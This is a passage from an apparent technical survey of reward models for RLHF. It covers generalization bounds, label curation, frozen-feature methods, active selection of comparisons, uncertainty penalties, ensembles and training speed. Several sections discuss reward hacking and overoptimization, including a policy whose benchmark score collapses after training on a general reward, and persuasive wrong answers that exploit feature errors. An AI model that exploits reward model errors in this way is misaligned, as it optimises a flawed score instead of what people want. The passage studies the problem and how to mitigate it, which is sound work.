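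The counting bound of Zhan and colleagues doesn't need a positive eigenvalue, but it is no more informative here. For 8 billion 16-bit weights and 26 million comparisons, its bound on the mean squared error in choice probabilities is about 6,800, although that error cannot exceed 1. These models are also far narrower than NTK theory requires. The smallest width requirement in the earlier table, n^6, is about 10^44, while their hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

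Developers can often measure the error that a complexity bound is meant to predict. During the first pass over the data, the loss on each batch is computed before the network is trained on that batch. If the batches are random samples, the average of these losses estimates the network's performance during that pass on new pairs from the same source, regardless of how many weights it has. A held-out set can be used to estimate the final model's performance.

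Log loss also includes the unpredictability of people's choices, and measuring that takes two independent labels per pair rather than one. Let Q be the predicted probability that a1 wins, P the true one, and y and y′ the two labels, each 1 if a1 wins and 0 otherwise. The product (Q − y)(Q − y′) then has expected value (Q − P)², the squared error of the prediction. With Q = 0.9 and P = 0.7, the product is 0.01 when a1 wins both times, −0.09 when the labels differ and 0.81 when a1 loses both times. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, they average 0.04, which is 0.2². If most pairs resemble this one, averaging the product over 10,000 pairs gives the mean squared error to within about 0.005.

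This gives developers the quantity that Zhan and colleagues bound using the size of the class, but only for pairs from the same source as the test pairs.

### Accuracy drops on the policy's own responses

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the source of the pairs matters. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the true reward and labeled all comparisons. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some reward models learned from responses in the public dataset UltraFeedback, others from responses the policy had written.

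The model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of policy pairs correctly. Benchmark accuracy would favour the first model, although it is less accurate on the responses from which policy training starts. The policy also changes during training, so the second model's 66.0% applies only to the start of training.

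Liu and colleagues report a related weakness of benchmarks. Among 31 leading open reward models, as scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve.

### Curated labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model

Realizability requires a reward that explains the labels, and that reward depends on how people label. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Training on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. When annotators also had written criteria for each pair and could use tools such as search engines, the score rose to 74.2. These gains could come from fewer mistakes or from a different standard of quality. The bounds depend on the number of comparisons and assume that one true reward generated the labels, so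 they don't distinguish between the two labelling procedures.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. We would expect this if the errors in the raw labels were systematic rather than random.

The curation breaks an assumption of the theory. For most of the 26 million pairs, language models and earlier reward models determine which labels are kept. One filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data. Suppose people prefer a1 to a2 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the filtering model gives a1 the higher reward. The filter then drops every label that favours a2, and the gap that best fits the remaining labels is infinite.

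Such filtering can improve the ranking of responses, and the benchmark results suggest that it does. But fitting a Bradley-Terry model relies on disagreement to estimate the size of a gap. Filtering removes that disagreement, so the labels are no longer independent draws with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Filtering may also help explain the large gaps in the table above.

### Freezing the features

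The usual way to keep the linear theory is to freeze the network body and fit only the output layer, as Zhu and colleagues do, although InstructGPT could train its features too. Freezing the body leaves only 4,096 weights to fit, and the 4,096-by-4,096 feature covariance matrix is small enough for developers to compute its smallest eigenvalue.

Current datasets are large enough to make the linear bound informative when reward gaps are small. With b0 = 1, C = 1 and λ negligible, the bound on the typical error in reward differences is 1.5 for 170,000 comparisons and 0.12 for 26 million. If gaps can reach 6.65, the bound for 26 million comparisons rises to 9.7, which is weak. A sharper analysis that divides by gamma only once would reduce this to about 0.35, ignoring constants.

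A small neural network on top of the frozen features, as in Sun and colleagues' analysis, is more flexible than a linear layer, but the slow nonparametric rates apply again.

The linear bound applies only if the features do not depend on the labels used to fit the output layer. Developers violate this condition when they train the whole network and then analyse its last layer on the same comparisons. Suppose 10,000 pairs are labelled by coin flips, and a network with one feature memorises the labels. The feature difference is 1 when a1 won and −1 when it lost. If the output weight must lie between −1 and 1, its MLE is 1. The error according to the linear formula is about 0.05, ignoring constants. But all true reward gaps are zero, so the learned gap is wrong by 1 on every pair.

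Developers can remove this dependence by training the body on half of the comparisons, freezing it, and refitting the output layer on the other half. With 13 million pairs for the second step and b0 = 1, the bound on the distance to the best linear reward in those features is 0.17. How far that best linear reward is from people's true reward remains unknown.

The guarantee also does not cover responses that the features misrepresent. If the body gives a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one the same hidden state, the output layer must give them the same score, and no analysis of that layer will reveal uncertainty. Repairs may therefore have to change the features. *HARVE* (2026), which studies how to make reward models harder to exploit, includes two fine-tuning baselines that freeze the output layer and adapt the features with low-rank adapters, the reverse of the usual compromise of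 freezing the features and training the output layer. The baselines use only 628 or 942 comparisons, while such adapters contain about 42 million weights in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Choosing comparisons with the last layer

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the last layer to decide which pairs people should label. For linear rewards, the Fisher information is the sum over pairs of

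p(1 − p) times the outer product of x with itself,

where x is the feature difference and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks pairs that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible. This shrinks the volume of the confidence region for the output weights.

An example with one feature shows why both factors matter. If the output weight is 1, x is also the reward gap, and the information in a comparison is x² p(1 − p).

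| Selection rule | Pair it prefers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain choice | x = 0 | 0 |
| D-optimality | x = 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time | 0.44 |
| Largest predicted gap | x = 10, if available | 0.005 |

The first rule ignores the feature difference, and the last ignores how predictable the label is.

Searching all subsets of a large pool is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues approximate the determinant using its gradient. This gives each pair its own score, proportional to p(1 − p) x·I⁻¹x, where I is the information matrix of the whole pool. Developers take the pairs with the highest scores. This method takes little compute, but it can select two pairs that provide nearly the same information.

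The experiments compared eight selection rules on two datasets, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimality and a version that also accounts for previously labelled pairs performed best overall and were the most stable. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient. These results are broader evidence for information-based selection than the HalfCheetah experiment, and they come from language models.

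The theory behind the rule still assumes known features and a reward that is linear in them. If developers retrain the body after each round of labelling, the information matrix from earlier rounds is based on features the model no longer uses. They can recompute it with the new features, but this brings back the problem of using the same labels twice.

### Uncertainty penalties and ensembles

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses final-layer embeddings to limit what the policy can exploit. The output weights are learned only from the preference data, so the method assigns more uncertainty to responses whose embeddings differ from those in the data, and penalises that uncertainty during policy training. The coverage norm of Zhu and colleagues is the corresponding measure in the linear theory. For 4,096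 features, the matrix in that norm has 16.8 million entries, about 0.2% of the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, so the penalty takes little computation.

As a form of pessimism, it has the same limits as other last-layer methods. It can detect an unusual combination of features, but if a response exploits an error in how the body computes those features, its embedding may look ordinary, which keeps the penalty small.

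Ensembles can detect some of these errors. Developers train several reward models from different random seeds and distrust a score when the models disagree, for instance by using the lowest score. If the bodies are trained separately, disagreement also reflects uncertainty about the features, but five full models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Models that share a frozen body and differ only in the output layer need little more memory and computation than a single model, but their disagreement measures much the same uncertainty as the last-layer norm.

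An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. Suppose five models each overrate long answers by 3, with individual deviations of about 0.2. Taking the lowest score reduces the reward by only about 0.23 on average, so most of the error remains. Experiments from 2023 are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues found that using ensembles conservatively greatly reduced overoptimization in a simulated setting. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and that members with different pretraining seeds work better than members that differ only in fine-tuning. Neither result provides a confidence guarantee, because the spread of a few trained networks need not bound the distance to the true reward.

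### What happens when a policy optimises the score

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller proxy models on its labels. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the outcome. For best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the margin parameter). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

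Results from Yuan and colleagues show how strong the effect can be with a recent reward model. They wanted policies to behave appropriately in social situations across cultures, and compared their specialised reward model with general ones. The table gives CultureForest benchmark scores with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward. The best-of-N rows pool several language models, and the training rows cover only Qwen3-4B.

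| Use of the reward model | CultureForest score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among responses | 56.9 |
| Best of 8 | 56.0 |
| Best of 16 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on this reward | 24.0 |

Best-of-16 sampling can make a response at most 16 times as likely. If no scores are tied, the factor M, which limits how much the policy can magnify an average reward error, is 256/31, or about 8.3. Errors in reward differences can then grow by at most a factor of √8.3, or about 2.9. Policy training has no such built-in limit, so it can lead to a much larger loss.

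Coverage is probably only part of the explanation. Best-of-N selection, which chooses among ordinary responses, already lowers the score, so the general reward also seems to measure something other than cultural appropriateness. The same training run raised scores on two other cultural benchmarks, from 3.27 to 3.52 on a five-point scale and from 73.1 to 76.7 out of 100. The policy reached 57.6 on CultureForest with the specialised reward, so reinforcement learning on these prompts doesn't by itself cause the collapse.

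*Rufus-Air* reports a better outcome with the 8-billion-parameter model from the same series. Training on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the monitored mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points.

The developers ran this stage last so that the policy spent less time optimising a reward it could exploit. They also penalised long responses and excluded prompts on which the reward model's judgements were poor. In trial runs, training on HelpSteer3 prompts had made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, and unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts had harmed coding. Like pessimism, these precautions are meant to keep training to conditions in which the reward model seems reliable. They do so by restricting the prompts, the responses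 and the amount of optimisation, without computing a confidence set.

### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Most guarantees for policies assume that training finds the policy they describe. Razin and colleagues show that training can take a very long time to do so even when the reward model is accurate. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of policy-gradient training, which makes responses with above-average scores more likely, also depends on how far apart the scores are.

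The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses drawn from the current policy. Suppose the policy produces each of three ordinary responses with probability about 1/3 and almost never produces a nonsensical fourth one.

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
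| Nonsensical | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. But nearly all of model A's reward range lies between the other responses and one that the policy doesn't give, so its reward variance under the policy is 0.00007, compared with 0.17 for model B. If the policy has one adjustable weight per response and there is no KL penalty, the true reward initially rises 25 times as fast under model B as under model A.

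Theorem 1 generalizes this to language models that produce text token by token. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger. The proof shows that low variance keeps both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The constant depends on the length of the text, the KL penalty and how sensitive the network is to its weights.

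By Theorem 2, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate reward gives one good response a clearly higher score and ranks nearly all other pairs of responses in the wrong order. The theorem covers only policies with a separate weight for every response, and the analysis assumes exact gradients.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B against each of the reward models described above and against a perfectly accurate model with compressed score differences. They put all scores on a common scale. The variance of the scores under the initial policy ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models, and was 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the compressed model. The table shows how each property correlated with progress after one pass over the prompts.

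| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in the reward used for training | Correlation with rise in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations rest on very few reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, and they describe early training, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Training on some learned rewards beats training on the true reward during the first passes, but with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

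Bounding the reward can lower its variance. With the sigmoid of Yuan and colleagues, the rewards of two responses at 0 and 1 units of spread above the median differ by 0.23. At 5 and 6 units above, they differ by 0.004, so a policy that already scores well gets nearly the same reward for all its responses.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that Yuan and colleagues and Rufus-Air both use, can compensate by dividing reward differences among responses to the same prompt by their standard deviation. The division enlarges errors along with real differences. In an example from *Rufus-Air*, only one of 16 responses to a search task succeeds, and that response gets the same training weight, 3.75, whether it scores 1.0 or 0.1 above the others. When a noisy language-model judge supplied the reward, training without the division had higher pass rates at every matched evaluation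 (55.8% to 64.8%, against 49.7% to 58.7% with it).
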